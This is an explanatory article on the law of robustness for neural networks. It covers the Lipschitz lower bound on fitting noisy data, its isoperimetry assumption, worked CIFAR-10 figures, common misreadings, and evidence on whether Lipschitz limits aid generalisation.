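Why might a wider network be able to fit its data more smoothly? Bubeck and Sellke gave a partial answer in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). If a network with $p$ parameters fits $n$ noisy examples with $d$ coordinates each, then, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant is at least about

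$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and that their labels lie between −1 and 1. The labels must be partly random, so that even the best possible predictor has a mean squared error $\sigma^2$ above zero. The network's training error must be below $\sigma^2$ by some amount $\varepsilon$, which is possible only if the network has fitted some of the noise. The parameters must be limited in size, and small changes to them must have a limited effect on the output.

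The inputs must also satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. As *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) defines it, every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\big)\;\le\;2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. In high dimensions, a smooth function then has almost the same value at nearly all inputs. With $d=3{,}072$ and $c=L=1$, the chance that the output differs from its average by 0.1 or more is less than one in two million. Normally distributed inputs with a length of about 1 behave in this way.

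This makes noise hard to fit smoothly, because the network's outputs must rise and fall with the random part of the labels, but a smooth function hardly varies. Bubeck and Sellke show that one function chosen in advance matches the noise well enough with probability at most about $2\exp(-\varepsilon^2nd/(10^4cL^2))$. A family with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^p$ noticeably different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. One of them is likely to succeed only if $p$ is at least of the order of $\varepsilon^2nd/L^2$, and solving for $L$ gives the law.

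For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, $nd$ is 50,000 times 3,072, or about 154 million. The formula gives 55 for 50,000 parameters, which is roughly the number needed to fit that many arbitrary labels. It gives 12 for a million parameters and falls to 1 only at 154 million. Fitting noise smoothly therefore seems to take about $d$ times as many parameters as fitting it at all.

These values leave out the theorem's constants, which are large. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) restates the theorem with the explicit lower limit $\frac{\varepsilon}{512}\sqrt{nd/(cQ)}$, where $Q$ is essentially $p$ times a logarithmic factor. Suppose a network with a million parameters fits 50,000 random labels of $\pm1$ exactly, so that $\varepsilon=1$. With $c=1$, the proven limit is then at most $12.4/512\approx0.024$. A trivial argument gives a higher limit. Two perpendicular inputs of length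 1 are 1.41 apart, so a network that outputs 1 for one and −1 for the other needs a constant of at least 1.41. The theorem is valid but uninformative at this scale, though it is still useful for showing how the required constant changes with $n$, $d$ and $p$.

Fitting photographs smoothly may take fewer parameters than the law of robustness suggests, because photographs do not vary equally in all directions. When Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 components, the 16 strongest contained about 72% of the variation. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves a version of the law without assuming isoperimetry.

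The law of robustness does not prove that more parameters make a network robust, though people often misread it that way. It sets a lower limit on the Lipschitz constant, so adding parameters removes an obstacle to a small constant but does not guarantee one. A network with a billion parameters can still be arbitrarily steep between its training examples, just as $\tanh(1000x)$ is steep between $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. "Robustness" in the law's name means a small global Lipschitz constant, and a large one does not make a network easy to fool.

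The law does not apply when the labels have no noise. If the label is simply the first coordinate of the input, the function $wx_1$ with $w=1$ fits any number of examples with one parameter and a Lipschitz constant of 1. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 coordinates each, the formula would give a minimum constant of about 12,000.

### Does the constant cause good generalisation?

In the double-descent results, the constant and the test loss change together as networks get wider, but width could affect each of them separately. Jiang and colleagues warn about experiments like this, which vary one setting and find that a measure follows the generalisation gap. Khromov and Singh offer a theoretical link. The constant limits how much a network's predictions vary between training runs with different random starting weights, and this variation contributes to the test loss. But this is again only an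 upper limit, so a network with a large constant could still give much the same predictions in every run. Khromov and Singh acknowledge that a matching lower limit is missing.

A better test is to change the limit on the constant and keep everything else the same. Béthune and colleagues came close to this by varying the loss temperature of a 1-Lipschitz network, which has the same effect on training as varying the limit. They trained on 2% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images. At low temperatures, which correspond to a strict limit, the generalisation gap was small even with little data, but accuracy soon stopped improving. At higher temperatures, the network needed more images to close the gap. An unconstrained network had a large gap.

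Limiting the Lipschitz constant seems to narrow the gap between training and test error, but partly by preventing the network from fitting its training data, so test error may not fall. In Chiron and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, relaxing the limit raised test accuracy. A stricter limit might well be better when there is little data or many labels are wrong.

Networks with the same Lipschitz limit can also differ greatly in test error. Prach and Lampert trained two networks with the same architecture and the same limit of 1, using different versions of one loss. The network with the wider margins made more than three times as many mistakes on test images.
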